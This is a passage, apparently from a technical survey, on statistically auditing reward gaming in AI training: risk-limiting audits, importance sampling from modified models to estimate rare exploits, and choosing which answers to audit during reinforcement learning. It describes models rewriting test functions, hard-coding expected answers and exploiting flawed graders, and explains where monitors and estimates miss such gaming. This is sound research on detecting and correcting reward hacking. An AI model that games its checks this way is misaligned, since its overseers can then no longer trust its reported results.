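Statisticians developed many of these ideas for elections. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials examine randomly drawn paper ballots until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough, or until they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result.

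In *RiLACS*, Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) run such audits with confidence sequences. For a contest between Alice and Bob, they count a vote for Alice as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and any other ballot as 1/2. Alice won if the average is above 1/2, so officials can stop once the confidence sequence's lower limit passes 1/2. If there are several losing candidates, the winner has to beat each one in a separate comparison. These comparisons need no correction for multiple testing because all of them have to succeed.

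They illustrate the method with the district of Waterloo in Canada's 2019 federal election, where the Liberal candidate received 31,085 of 63,708 votes. A simulated audit confirmed the win after checking about 160 ballots. They can set the stake from the reported vote totals, but in simulations large errors in those totals could make the audit much longer. When there are no reliable totals, they spread the money over many stakes and put more on those that work best in close contests.

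Waterloo needed so few ballots because the margin was large and votes for both leading candidates were common. Officials can also settle an inconclusive audit with a full count. A company can't ask experts to check a million outputs, so a reward-gaming audit that runs out of budget may end without an answer.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extend the approach to company accounts. They want to know what fraction of the total money the accounts misstate, so a large transaction matters more than a small one. An auditor keeps drawing transactions until the confidence interval is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. The method has three parts:

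- The auditor draws transactions with probability proportional to their value.
- If an AI system predicts the misstatements accurately, the auditor multiplies each value by the prediction before setting the probabilities.
- If nobody knows how accurate the predictions are, the auditor leaves the probabilities alone and uses the predictions only to reduce noise in the estimate. The method learns from the audits how much weight to give them.

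The auditor can also narrow the interval with simple arithmetic. The total misstatement is at least the amount already found, and at most that amount plus the value of the unaudited transactions.

In simulations, drawing by value gave narrower intervals than drawing uniformly in all four settings. Without the arithmetic limits, uniform sampling required auditing every transaction to reach the target width. AI predictions within 10% of the truth reduced the number of audits further. Predictions of unknown quality also saved many audits when they were closely related to the truth, but fewer as the relationship weakened.

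The largest savings require each prediction to be within a known percentage of the true misstatement, so a transaction with no misstatement must get a prediction of exactly zero. Gaming monitors can't meet this condition. A monitor would have to score every clean output zero, and if it could, the auditor wouldn't need experts. The more cautious use of predictions is still valid for gaming, but as with prediction-powered inference, a prediction such as a 4% chance of gaming is too vague to save many audits.

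### Hunting for a weak spot

Some auditors don't want an average rate. They follow hunches, use the last result to decide where to look next, and stop when they are satisfied. Zhou and colleagues show that betting can still give these auditors a valid test of a different claim, that every sizeable group of inputs meets some standard. The auditor draws each audit at random from whichever group the auditor currently suspects.

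In the invented case, the claim might be that no group making up at least 1% of the pool has a gaming rate above 1%. The auditor suspects the flagged outputs and bets that their rate is 4%. Each hit multiplies the money by 4, and each clean audit multiplies it by 0.97. Five hits in 125 audits, the average result at a 4% rate, would turn one unit into about 25, which is enough to reject the claim.

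Zhou and colleagues tested this on science questions after planting a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 answers. Fixed strategies, such as sampling equally from known groups, often failed to find it, and the flawed system frequently passed the audit.

A pass therefore means only that this auditor's search found no weakness. It supports a claim about the whole system only if the search would eventually have found any weak group that exists. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has used the full search budget, because an adaptive auditor might still find a weakness with the remaining audits.

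### Finding when gaming began

A developer who finds gaming at the end of training will want to know when it started, so they can return to an earlier version of the model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that searches outputs saved during training for the point where gaming began.

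In their experiments, a language model scored answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The researchers secretly added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as a favoured word or self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score. They dated the start of gaming to the step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. The searching agent had access to the tasks, rubrics, answers and combined scores, but not the bonus.

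Wang and colleagues describe four searches in detail. Three gave dates of steps 91, 115 and 480, all within two steps of the reference dates of 91, 116 and 478. In each, the agent sampled widely across training, identified a suspicious feature, measured how common it was at several steps, and then searched closely around the steps where it became more common.

In the fourth search, an early trial with a different model, the agent reported that gaming began at step 631, but the reference start was step 116. The agent had mainly compared the first and last checkpoints (saved stages of training). It correctly recognised gaming in the last one and reported that step as the start, although its evidence showed only that gaming had become common at some point between the two.

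More checkpoints help only if the auditor checks enough answers from each. A simpler monitor in the same study checked three answers at each of 16 steps and missed the gaming in three of six runs. If 20% of answers have the feature, a random sample of three will miss it about half the time.

Even the successful searches found when the feature became common, not when it first appeared. At the reference date, the feature must appear in at least 15% to 30% of top-scoring answers, depending on the threshold. Dating much rarer gaming would take far more audits. If an auditor divides 1,000 audits equally among ten checkpoints, the audits of a checkpoint that games in 1% of its outputs will find no gaming 37% of the time. The auditor might then conclude that gaming began later and return to a version that already had it. In the LeetCode environment, the model used or attempted the trick in 0.09%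 of its answers before training began, and 100 audits of that version would have found nothing 91% of the time.

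## Measuring very rare gaming by sampling a modified model

All the plans so far rely on gaming turning up in the model's own outputs. If it turns up once in 100,000 outputs, an audit with a limited budget won't find much of it. An auditor who can run the model and read its token probabilities can instead build a modified version that games far more often, and audit that version's outputs. Statisticians call the modified version the *proposal model* and the original the *target*. The auditor weights each hit, as with logged outputs, but here the weight depends on how likely each model was to write that output. The weighted hits give an estimate of how often the target games on the tasks used, not how much gaming a log contains.

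### How the correction works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an output's tokens gives the probability of the whole output. Let p(y) be the probability of output y under the target, and q(y) its probability under the proposal. After N draws from the proposal, the estimated gaming rate is

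(1/N) × sum of p(y)/q(y) over all hits

Dividing by q(y) cancels the proposal's probability of generating each output, just as dividing by the audit probability cancels the chance that a logged output is audited. The estimate therefore equals the target's true gaming rate on average.

Sampling from a modified model can greatly reduce the number of audits needed. Suppose the agent in the invented case games 0.05% of its outputs, and a proposal makes every gamed output exactly 400 times as likely. The proposal then games 20% of its outputs, so 1,000 audits produce about 200 hits. Weighting each hit by 1/400 gives an estimate of 0.05%, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. It would take about 500,000 random audits of the target to match that precision.

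The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal can produce every gamed output that the target can. Common sampling settings break this condition because they drop unlikely tokens, which gives some outputs zero probability. The probabilities in the formula must match the sampling settings the auditor used. The auditor must also choose the proposal first, then make a fixed number of new draws for the final estimate.

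An agent's output also depends on users and tools, whose responses have probabilities the auditor doesn't know. These probabilities cancel if both models face the same users and tools. Angell and colleagues use this to give a formula for conversations of several turns, but they tested only single replies.

Labels have to be very accurate, because one false positive can outweigh hundreds of true positives. In the example, clean outputs are slightly less common under the proposal than under the target, so their weight is about 1.25. If the auditor wrongly labels one clean output as gamed, that error counts as much as 500 true positives and raises the estimate from 0.05% to about 0.18%.

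Long outputs make the weights unstable. Suppose the two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% at each token, independently of the other tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, a typical weight would be too high or too low by a factor of about 22,000. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling only the first few tokens from the proposal and the rest from the target. The later tokens have the same probability under this combined procedure as under the target, so they don't affect the weight.

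### When the proposal misses the main route

A proposal can produce plenty of gaming and still give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the target replaces the test file once in a million outputs and hard-codes the expected answers once in 10,000, so its true gaming rate is about one in 10,000. The proposal replaces the test file in 20% of its outputs but hard-codes answers only once in 100,000.

An auditor who draws 1,000 outputs from this proposal will find about 200 replaced test files. In 99% of such runs, the auditor will find no hard-coded answers, and the estimate will be roughly one in a million, which is 100 times too low. In the other 1%, a hard-coded answer appears with a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, which is 100 times too high. These rare high estimates bring the average over all runs to the correct value.

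Sampling the target directly would have been better here. A thousand draws from it have a 10% chance of including a hard-coded answer, compared with 1% for the proposal.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If r is the proposal's gaming rate, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

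[ (1 − r)/r + D/r ] / N

The first term shrinks as the proposal games more often. D measures how much the proposal's mix of gamed outputs differs from the target's, and is zero if the proposal makes every gamed output more likely by the same factor. The standard error in this example would then be 6% of the true rate. But the proposal strongly favours the rarer trick, so D is about 20,000 and the standard error is roughly ten times the true rate.

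The auditor can limit the error by taking half the draws from the target itself. No weight can then exceed 2, just as a minimum audit probability limits the weights for logged outputs. This prevents most of the extreme overestimates, but the 1,000 draws would still contain no hard-coded answers about 95% of the time.

### A test on reward hacking

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried the approach on reward gaming and ran into this problem. It wanted to know whether a training run was likely to produce a model that games. If training generated N outputs and the estimated rate of gaming were many orders of magnitude below 1/N, the model would probably never produce an exploit that training could reinforce.

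The researchers used the software library djinn to generate 1,200 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate flaw in their graders. One kind of grader skips all its tests if the submitted code contains a certain phrase. Another lets the submitted code supply the function that decides whether its answers are correct. Each problem came with a hint about its flaw. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed grader but failed a secure one.

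They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on examples of some kinds of exploit and saved checkpoints during training. They then estimated how often each checkpoint would use kinds of exploit it had not been trained on.

To make exploits more common, the researchers trained a second copy of the model, the donor, to go straight from a problem to an exploit without reasoning. When the donor was allowed to reason again, its reasoning often led toward the exploit. They took the opening words of that reasoning and had the model under study continue from there. They weighted each successful exploit by the probability that the model under study would produce those opening words, divided by the probability that the donor would.

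The opening words need to lead to exploits and be something the model might plausibly write. At the first checkpoint, a typical five-word opening from the donor had a probability of about one in 7 million, and 4.1% of attempts that began this way ended in an exploit. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were far less likely, at about one in 3 trillion, and led to exploits only 0.5% of the time. Longer openings from the donor led to exploits more often, 18.6% of the time at 100 words, but they also let the weights vary more.

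EleutherAI compared the estimates with direct measurements, mostly from 64 attempts per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | about 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
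| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 110% | 44% | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

The estimated exploit rate for the first checkpoint was 3.0 × 10^−9, but the measured rate was 2.9 × 10^−4. A million attempts would almost certainly contain no exploits at the estimated rate, but about 290 at the measured rate. The measurement is rough because it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even the lower end of a 95% interval for that count, about 0.002%, is some 8,000 times the estimate.

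From checkpoint 44 onward, the estimates were within a factor of six, but by then direct sampling could already detect exploits easily. Some later estimates exceed 100%, which is impossible for a true rate but can happen when a few large weights push the sum above one.

The early estimates were too low because the donor's reasoning didn't resemble the reasoning that usually came before an exploit. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning contained no such words in 62.5% of the 56 exploits they examined. In those cases the model apparently reasoned normally and happened to write code that exploited the flaw. By checkpoint 44 that share had fallen to 16.7%, and in the typical exploit the first such word appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning. The donor's openings, by contrast, steered the model toward deliberate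 exploits from the start.

Four of the more complicated kinds of exploit fit this explanation. None appeared in direct sampling before checkpoint 25, when the estimate for these four was 0.081% and the measured rate was 0.099%. Such exploits may need deliberate reasoning, which the donor's openings would cover well. But EleutherAI notes that the estimates for all kinds of exploit were starting to converge around then.

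The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI tried to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of a model's answers, using only how fast the estimate rose over the first few checkpoints. The AUC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. Openings from an unrelated donor gave an AUC of 0.82 with three checkpoints, and openings by Claude did no better than guessing.

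EleutherAI doubts that this would carry over to real training. The test had 16 cases, and most of the ten negative cases came from control models trained on other data, so the task was mainly to tell a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. Only two kinds of exploit failed to emerge in the exploit-trained model, and random guessing would have about a 4% chance of ranking both below the six that did. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, because it was cheaper and more predictable than the reinforcement learning that usually leads to reward gaming. A real training run could also produce an exploit that nobody had thought to monitor.

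### Other ways to reach rare failures

Several methods from 2026 address the same problem but were tested on other failures. They differ mainly in how they make the failure more common.

Angell and colleagues change the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They take the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and use it to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. They then use a search on a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer, how far to blend the steered model with the target, and when to switch back to the target. An auditor could compute a similar difference from gamed and honest outputs, but would need examples of gaming first.

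Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues' method, trains a copy of the model toward the failure without needing examples. It rewards the copy for something that makes the failure more likely, and penalises it for moving away from the target's probabilities. The penalty becomes stronger when the weights start to vary too much. An auditor of coding agents might reward commands that edit a test file. But the copy could then miss other forms of gaming, and Yang and colleagues warn that the penalty can't recover routes that the reward systematically leaves out.

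Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), by Reichherzer and colleagues, uses two versions of one model, such as checkpoints from before and after safety training. If training made a failure rarer, reversing the change should make it more common. For each possible next token u, ALE sets

log p_α(u) = log p_before(u) + α × [log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)] − constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the later version and 0 the earlier one, while positive values go beyond the earlier version. ALE first samples at many values of α without labelling anything, and measures how far each setting moves the model from the earlier version. This helps it choose a setting where failures are common but have not yet taken over. Then it labels one batch of outputs there.

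ALE estimates the failure rate at the chosen setting from the failures in that batch. It uses their token probabilities to estimate how quickly the rate falls as α decreases, then extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the original models. In one batch at α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or 12.1%. If the natural logarithm of the rate fell by 1.2 per unit of α, a slope chosen here for illustration, the rate for the later version at α = −1 would be 12.1% × e^(−1.2 × 5.5), or about 0.016%. ALE also calculates the ordinary weighted estimate from the same batch as a check.

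*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics that needs no proposal model. The target model generates many outputs in parallel, pausing at set points. At each pause, the method groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies some from the likelier groups and drops some from the others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 equally weighted partial outputs look suspicious. The method might continue 500 copies from those 10 and 500 from the other 990. The suspicious group still has 1% of the total weight, so each of its copies gets 0.002%, and each of the others gets 0.198%. The final estimate is the total weight of the outputs that fail, and it is unbiased no matter how poor the grouping is.

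*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies how often a random input makes one particular token the model's top choice. The method repeatedly keeps the activations closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them, which splits one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% survive each step, nine steps reach a rate of one in a billion. The copies follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so errors in the fit bias the estimate. An agent's gaming involves thousands of tokens, so the method would need major changes before an auditor could use it to measure gaming.

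### Access, cost and accuracy

The lowest rate in the table is the lowest at which the researchers could compare estimates with a reliable reference.

| Method | Access needed | Cost in the tests | Accuracy | Lowest rate checked | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prefixes (EleutherAI) | Weights, to train a donor | One to three attempts per problem and setting | Up to 97,000 times too low | About 1 in 3,400 | Reward gaming |
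| Steered proposals (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | 500 to 1,000 samples per request, plus a search for settings | Generally agreed with 10,000 direct samples | About 1 in 10,000 | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, to train a copy | 38,400 training outputs, then 128 samples | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 | About 1 in a billion | Chosen words, profanity |
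| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities of two versions | 1,024 labelled outputs, plus an unlabelled scan | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of 3 | A few in 100,000 | Insecure code |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial outputs; activations help | 14,336 samples for the rarest failures | Right on average, but single runs vary widely | About 1 in 80,000 | Toxic stories, harmful answers |
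| Activation search (Parulekar and Liu) | Weights | A separate search for each token | Less biased than its main rival, but more scattered | About 1 in a billion | Single tokens in very small models |

Yang and colleagues reached rates of one in a billion because they chose events they could measure in another way. To find how often a model writes a certain word, they averaged the probability it gave that word at each step, which works even if the word never appears. Nobody can do this for gaming, because gaming depends on what a whole program does. Their outputs were also at most 50 tokens long, and their largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters.

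Training a proposal saves computing time only when failures are very rare. In one test, Yang and colleagues estimated how often three words would all appear in a short text, which happened in 0.05% of outputs, the same rate as gaming in the invented pool. Estimating this rate to within a factor of ten 95% of the time took 384 samples from the proposal, compared with 5,927 from the target. But with training included, the method used about 11 times as much computing time as direct sampling. For single words rarer than one in 10 million, it used hundreds of times less computing time than direct sampling, even with training included.

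Expert checks usually cost an auditor more than computing time. Training in Iterative Unalignment also requires checking every training output for the failure. This is trivial when a word search can detect the failure, but would take 38,400 labels for gaming. ALE needs fewer labels. On short pieces of code, it used about 14,300 across all its tests, compared with about 56,100 for a version of steered sampling that chose its settings from labelled outputs. ALE's scan brought the total number of samples to about 50,200, but most needed no label.

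Weighted Ensemble had a smaller advantage. In its main test, a small model wrote a toxic story about 12.4 times per million attempts. The best variant averaged 12.9 per million over 40 runs, with a standard deviation between runs of 20 per million. Direct samples of the same size would have had a standard deviation of 29 per million, so direct sampling would need roughly twice as many samples to match the method's precision. The steered proposals did worse than direct sampling in this test, with a standard deviation of 37 per million.

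Weighted Ensemble lets the auditor change the definition of failure after sampling. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity, the true rate rose to 289 per million. Weighted Ensemble estimated 285 per million from the old samples. The steered proposals gave an estimate of only 121 because they had concentrated on the narrower kind of failure. Being able to reuse samples this way would help an auditor who discovers a new kind of gaming halfway through an audit.

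### Checking an estimate

The usual diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the hits. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

A hundred hits with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one hit has 99% of the total weight, the effective sample size is about 1, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that one output. A low effective sample size is therefore a good reason to distrust the estimate.

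A high effective sample size is much weaker evidence, because the formula includes only the hits that occurred. In the example with two routes, 99% of runs would find about 200 replaced test files with equal weights, so the effective sample size would be about 200 even though the estimate would be 100 times too low. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues grouped partial outputs at random, that variant had the highest effective sample size in their comparison, 4,085, but its estimate was zero in 91% of runs.

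Another check is to average the weights of all the draws, including the clean ones. The average should be close to 1. This check can reveal programming errors or a very poor proposal, but it won't reveal a missing route to rare gaming. In the two-route example, the missing outputs would lower the average by only 0.0001, while random variation in 1,000 draws changes it by about 0.016.

Repeating the analysis doesn't help if every run misses the same outputs. On one coding task, Reichherzer and colleagues measured a failure rate of 0.012%, but the weighted estimate from ALE's batch was 77 times too low. Even the upper end of the 95% interval from resampling that batch was 50 times too low. None of the failing programs found by direct sampling appeared among the failures in the batch. The straight-line estimate from the same batch was only 31% too high, so an auditor would have seen a large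 gap between the two estimates and had reason to doubt them. On another task, however, both estimates were far too low, the straight-line one by a factor of eight.

Pushing a model further toward failure can make such misses more likely. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues increased α by 3 beyond the setting that ALE had chosen. The median error was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a milder setting, a single program had accounted for 99.1% of that estimate, and the new batch did not include it.

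Sampling directly from the target is the strongest check on the estimate. In the two-route example, 30,000 direct samples would have a 95% chance of including a hard-coded answer. If the rate were one in a million, they would have only a 3% chance of including any gaming, so a single hit would cast serious doubt on the estimate. The auditor can also calculate how likely the proposal was to produce that output. A weight far above those of the other hits shows that the proposal undersamples this kind of gaming. With 1,000 expert audits, however, the chance of finding such a hit is only about 10%.

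If gaming is too rare to measure, the auditor can test the method where gaming is more common, such as on a later checkpoint. But success there doesn't guarantee accuracy at lower rates. EleutherAI's method was accurate to within a factor of four at checkpoint 76, where 35% of attempts were exploits, but off by a factor of 97,000 at checkpoint 1. Similarly, the comparison by Angell and colleagues leaves out requests for which 10,000 direct samples found no harmful answer, so it can't show whether their lowest estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are right.

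The reference labels can also be wrong. On one coding task, direct sampling of two later checkpoints found 13 failures in 150,000 outputs. Reichherzer and colleagues report that all 13 programs loaded their data safely and failed the security test only because they didn't catch an error. As real failures become rarer, quirks of the test can account for most of the recorded failures.

The score used to evaluate a method can also hide underestimates. Yang and colleagues point out that, under squared relative error, an estimate of zero scores 1 and an estimate ten times too high scores 81. A method that almost always misses the failure can therefore look better than one that finds it. Yang and colleagues instead report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of runs. Parulekar and Liu found that their method beat its main rival on most scores that treat overestimates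 and underestimates alike, but did worse when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, because the rival tended to overestimate. The rival could be the better choice for a safety audit, where a low estimate may lead to the release of a bad model.

A weighted estimate can support a lower limit on the gaming rate more easily than an upper one. The estimate is never negative and equals the true rate on average, so it is at least 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of runs. If the labels are right, dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit at 95% confidence. For example, an estimate of one in 10,000 gives a lower limit of one in 200,000.

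There is no such shortcut for an upper limit, because the proposal may rarely or never produce the most common kind of gaming. If the auditor could prove that the proposal makes every gamed output at least 100 times as likely, a clean audit of N draws would give a limit of 3/(100 × N). But a language model can write too many outputs for anyone to check this. EleutherAI likewise concludes that its estimates can't certify that a training run is unlikely to produce reward hacking.

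## Dividing an audit budget and reporting the result

An auditor usually has several goals and one budget. In the invented case, using all 1,000 audits on flagged outputs is the best way to find gamed outputs, but the lowest zero-failure bound comes from auditing only random ones. An auditor who wants both has to split the budget and accept finding fewer gamed outputs and reporting a higher bound.

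### Splitting the budget by goal

1. Write down the result each goal needs, such as ten confirmed hits or an upper limit of 0.5%.
2. Reserve the random audits first. A clean sample needs about 3 divided by the target limit, so a limit of 0.5% takes 600 audits.
3. Reserve the audits of flagged outputs. Divide the number of hits wanted by the expected share of flagged outputs that are gamed. At 4%, ten hits take about 250 audits.
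4. Reserve audits for checking the monitor and the reviewers. The random audits are mostly of unflagged outputs, so they also test the monitor, but measuring what reviewers miss takes planted cases.
5. If audits will also correct training, give them a separate budget, because a different rule selects them.
6. If the total is too high, drop a goal or loosen its target before the first audit.

Random audits come first because extra audits of flagged outputs can't make up for a small random sample. But each additional random audit helps less than the one before. If the random audits find no gaming, going from 100 to 200 lowers the upper limit on the gaming rate from about 3% to 1.5%, while going from 900 to 1,000 lowers it only from 0.33% to 0.30%. Every 100 audits of flagged outputs find about four more cases of gaming, however many the auditor has already done.

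The check on the monitor needs more audits if the auditor is considering several monitors or thresholds. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives sample sizes for systems that narrow a large collection to a list of candidates. To show with 95% confidence that one system misses at most 5%, an auditor needs 59 clean audits of what it excluded. For ten systems, the allowed 5% chance of a wrong conclusion is split equally among them, so each needs 104 clean audits. By the same calculation, a 0.5% limit on what a monitor misses requires 598 clean audits for one threshold and 1,058 for each of ten.

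The US Internal Revenue Service splits its audits by goal. It examines a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and separately audits suspicious returns to collect money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random sample to simulate different ways to choose 600 returns a year to audit. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random audits, but the estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4%. Making 10% of the audits random reduced that error to 6.1% and still recovered $41.3 million.

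A 10% random share would be far too small for rare gaming. Nearly half of the random tax audits found an underpayment of at least $200, whereas 100 random audits of the invented pool would have only a 5% chance of finding any gaming. Even for taxes, Henderson and colleagues got a noisy estimate when they used only a small random share. Its standard deviation was 37% of the true value, compared with 15% when all 600 audits were random.

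### A plan with 600 random and 400 flagged audits

Suppose the auditor of the invented pool draws 600 outputs at random from the whole pool and another 400 from the flagged outputs. The table compares this split with using the whole budget for either sample alone.

| Plan | Average number of hits | Chance of at least one hit | Upper limit if the random audits are clean | Standard error of the estimated rate, in percentage points |
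|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | 0.5 | 39% | 0.30% | 0.071 |
| 600 random, 400 flagged | 16 | over 99.9% | 0.50% | 0.042 |
| 1,000 flagged | 40 | over 99.9% | none of any use | no estimate for the pool |

The split raises the limit from 0.30% to 0.50%, but the auditor gets about 16 examples of gaming instead of probably none. The 0.50% limit comes from the random audits alone, so hits among the flagged outputs don't affect it. The random audits have a 26% chance of also containing at least one hit. If they contain exactly one, the limit rises to 0.79%.

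To estimate the rate, the auditor can treat all 1,000 audits as a stratified sample, which gives a standard error close to the best stratified plan's 0.038 points.

This plan includes no planted cases. Replacing 60 of the flagged audits with planted outputs would reduce the average number of hits to about 14. If the reviewers caught all 60 and the random audits were clean, the limit would be 0.65%, but it would then account for gaming that the reviewers miss.

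No division of 1,000 audits can support a limit of 0.05%, which would take about 6,000 random audits that all find no gaming. In the invented pool, where the true rate is exactly 0.05%, even 6,000 random audits would find no gaming only 5% of the time.

### Why correcting training takes audits

Audits can also correct a model while it is training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which the automatic check that decides the reward accepts some wrong answers. They prove that even a complete log of answers, rewards and model updates looks the same whether or not any accepted answer is wrong, because the check rewards accepted answers equally, right or wrong. No correction based on that log alone can guarantee less gaming without also making correct answers less likely.

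These are worst-case results. A monitor that reads the code may still recognise gaming if its assumptions about correct work are right, but it cannot confirm those assumptions from the log. An audit adds the missing information by showing whether a particular answer is correct. Moya and colleagues show that auditing only some answers can reduce gaming and increase correct work if the correction outweighs the pressure from the flawed reward.

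### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested which answers to audit during training. They used GRPO, a common training method in which a model writes a group of answers to each problem. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

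Each environment had a weak check that decided the reward and a strong check that could expose gaming:

- In the LeetCode environment, where a model can replace `run_tests()`, the weak check runs whichever version of the function it finds. The strong check runs the problem's real tests.
- In Countdown-Code, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes its own solution and test files, so it can pass the weak check by changing the target to match its expression. The strong check uses the original numbers and target.

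The audit rule sorts the groups by how many answers pass the weak check. Starting with the group that has the fewest passes, it applies the strong check to every passing answer in each group until it reaches its budget, which is a set share of the batch's passing answers. If the next group would exceed the budget, the rule audits it with a probability that keeps the average number of strong checks equal to the budget.

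Groups with few passes come first because a gamed answer gains most when few others pass. If k of K answers pass and the rest all get the same lower reward, each pass has an advantage of

√[ (K − 1) × (K − k) / (K × k) ]

In a group of 16 answers, a passing answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if 12 pass. If all 16 pass, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

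The size of the penalty for a caught answer also matters. If a pass earns a and an ordinary failure earns b, a caught answer gets 2b − a. In the LeetCode environment, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, so the penalty is −2.5. Suppose four answers in a group of 16 are gamed and the other 12 fail. Before the audit, the average reward is 1.25, so the gamed answers are 2.25 above it and the failures are 0.75 below. After the audit catches all four, the average is −0.25, so the gamed answers are 2.25 below it and the failures are 0.75 above, which exactly reverses the push toward gaming. If the caught answers got the failure reward of 0.5 instead, all 16 rewards would be equal and the group would not push the model in either direction.

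### Results in two environments

The LeetCode tests started with a Qwen3-4B model that gamed 24% of its answers. Training continued for 40 more steps, with a budget to audit 33% of passing answers. Over the last ten steps, the three runs that first audited the groups with the fewest passes gamed at most 0.16% of answers. Auditing whole groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left gaming at 36% to 52%. Auditing single answers at random left it at 46% to 56%, about the same as the 53% with no audits.

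Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many strong checks as either random plan. As gaming declined, fewer answers passed, so auditing the same share of passing answers took fewer checks. Over the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the checks under this plan caught a gamed answer, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were audited in random order.

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes was not enough without the penalty. In a separate test that audited eight such groups at every step, gaming was 46% when caught answers received only the failure reward and 0.04% with the penalty.

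The Countdown-Code tests used Qwen2.5-3B and an audit budget of 28%. They included a correction based on inverse audit probabilities, like the weights in a sampling plan. The intended reward for a gamed answer is −0.8, but auditing catches only 28% of gamed answers, and the rest receive 1.2. To bring the average to −0.8, a caught answer receives 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.9. The table also includes a method from the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch* (Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, 2026), which applies a similar correction to whole groups.

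| Audit plan | Gaming in the last ten steps | Accuracy on new problems, compared with fewest passes first | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | below 1% | – | about 1,400 |
| Whole groups at random (one run) | 50% | 5.3 points lower | 2,368 |
| Inverse probability, single answers | below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 1,225 to 1,355 |
| Inverse probability, whole groups (Sakib and colleagues) | 0.35% to 2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | 1,429 in one run |
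| Every passing answer | 0.12% in one run | from 2.1 points higher to 2.2 lower | about 5,000 |

Both inverse-probability methods aim to match a full audit on average, and the full audit did well. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the lost accuracy to random variation in the corrections and to how the methods allocated audits. They haven't identified which part of the variation reduces accuracy. Large weights can be acceptable in a sampling plan for measuring a rate, because the auditor adds up all the results before using them. In training, however, each noisy correction changes the model before the next one is applied.

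Dividing by the standard deviation can also weaken a very large penalty, because it limits how negative an advantage can be. The single-answer method did not use this step, and when Li and colleagues added it, gaming settled at 19%.

They also tried an adapted version of the correction by Moya and colleagues, and gaming rose to 65%. The original correction had made the model collapse within one step in this setting. The adaptation lacked the original's guarantees and was not a direct test of it.

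### Why another method starts with the most passes

Sakib and colleagues recommend the opposite order, starting with groups that have more passes. Li and colleagues say their work uses a fixed set of coding-agent attempts and trains no model. It aims to estimate, with as little random error as possible, the training signal that the full set of tests would have given.

Their correction audits a whole group with probability q. If the audit takes place, it changes each answer's advantage by

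(advantage after a full audit − advantage before) / q

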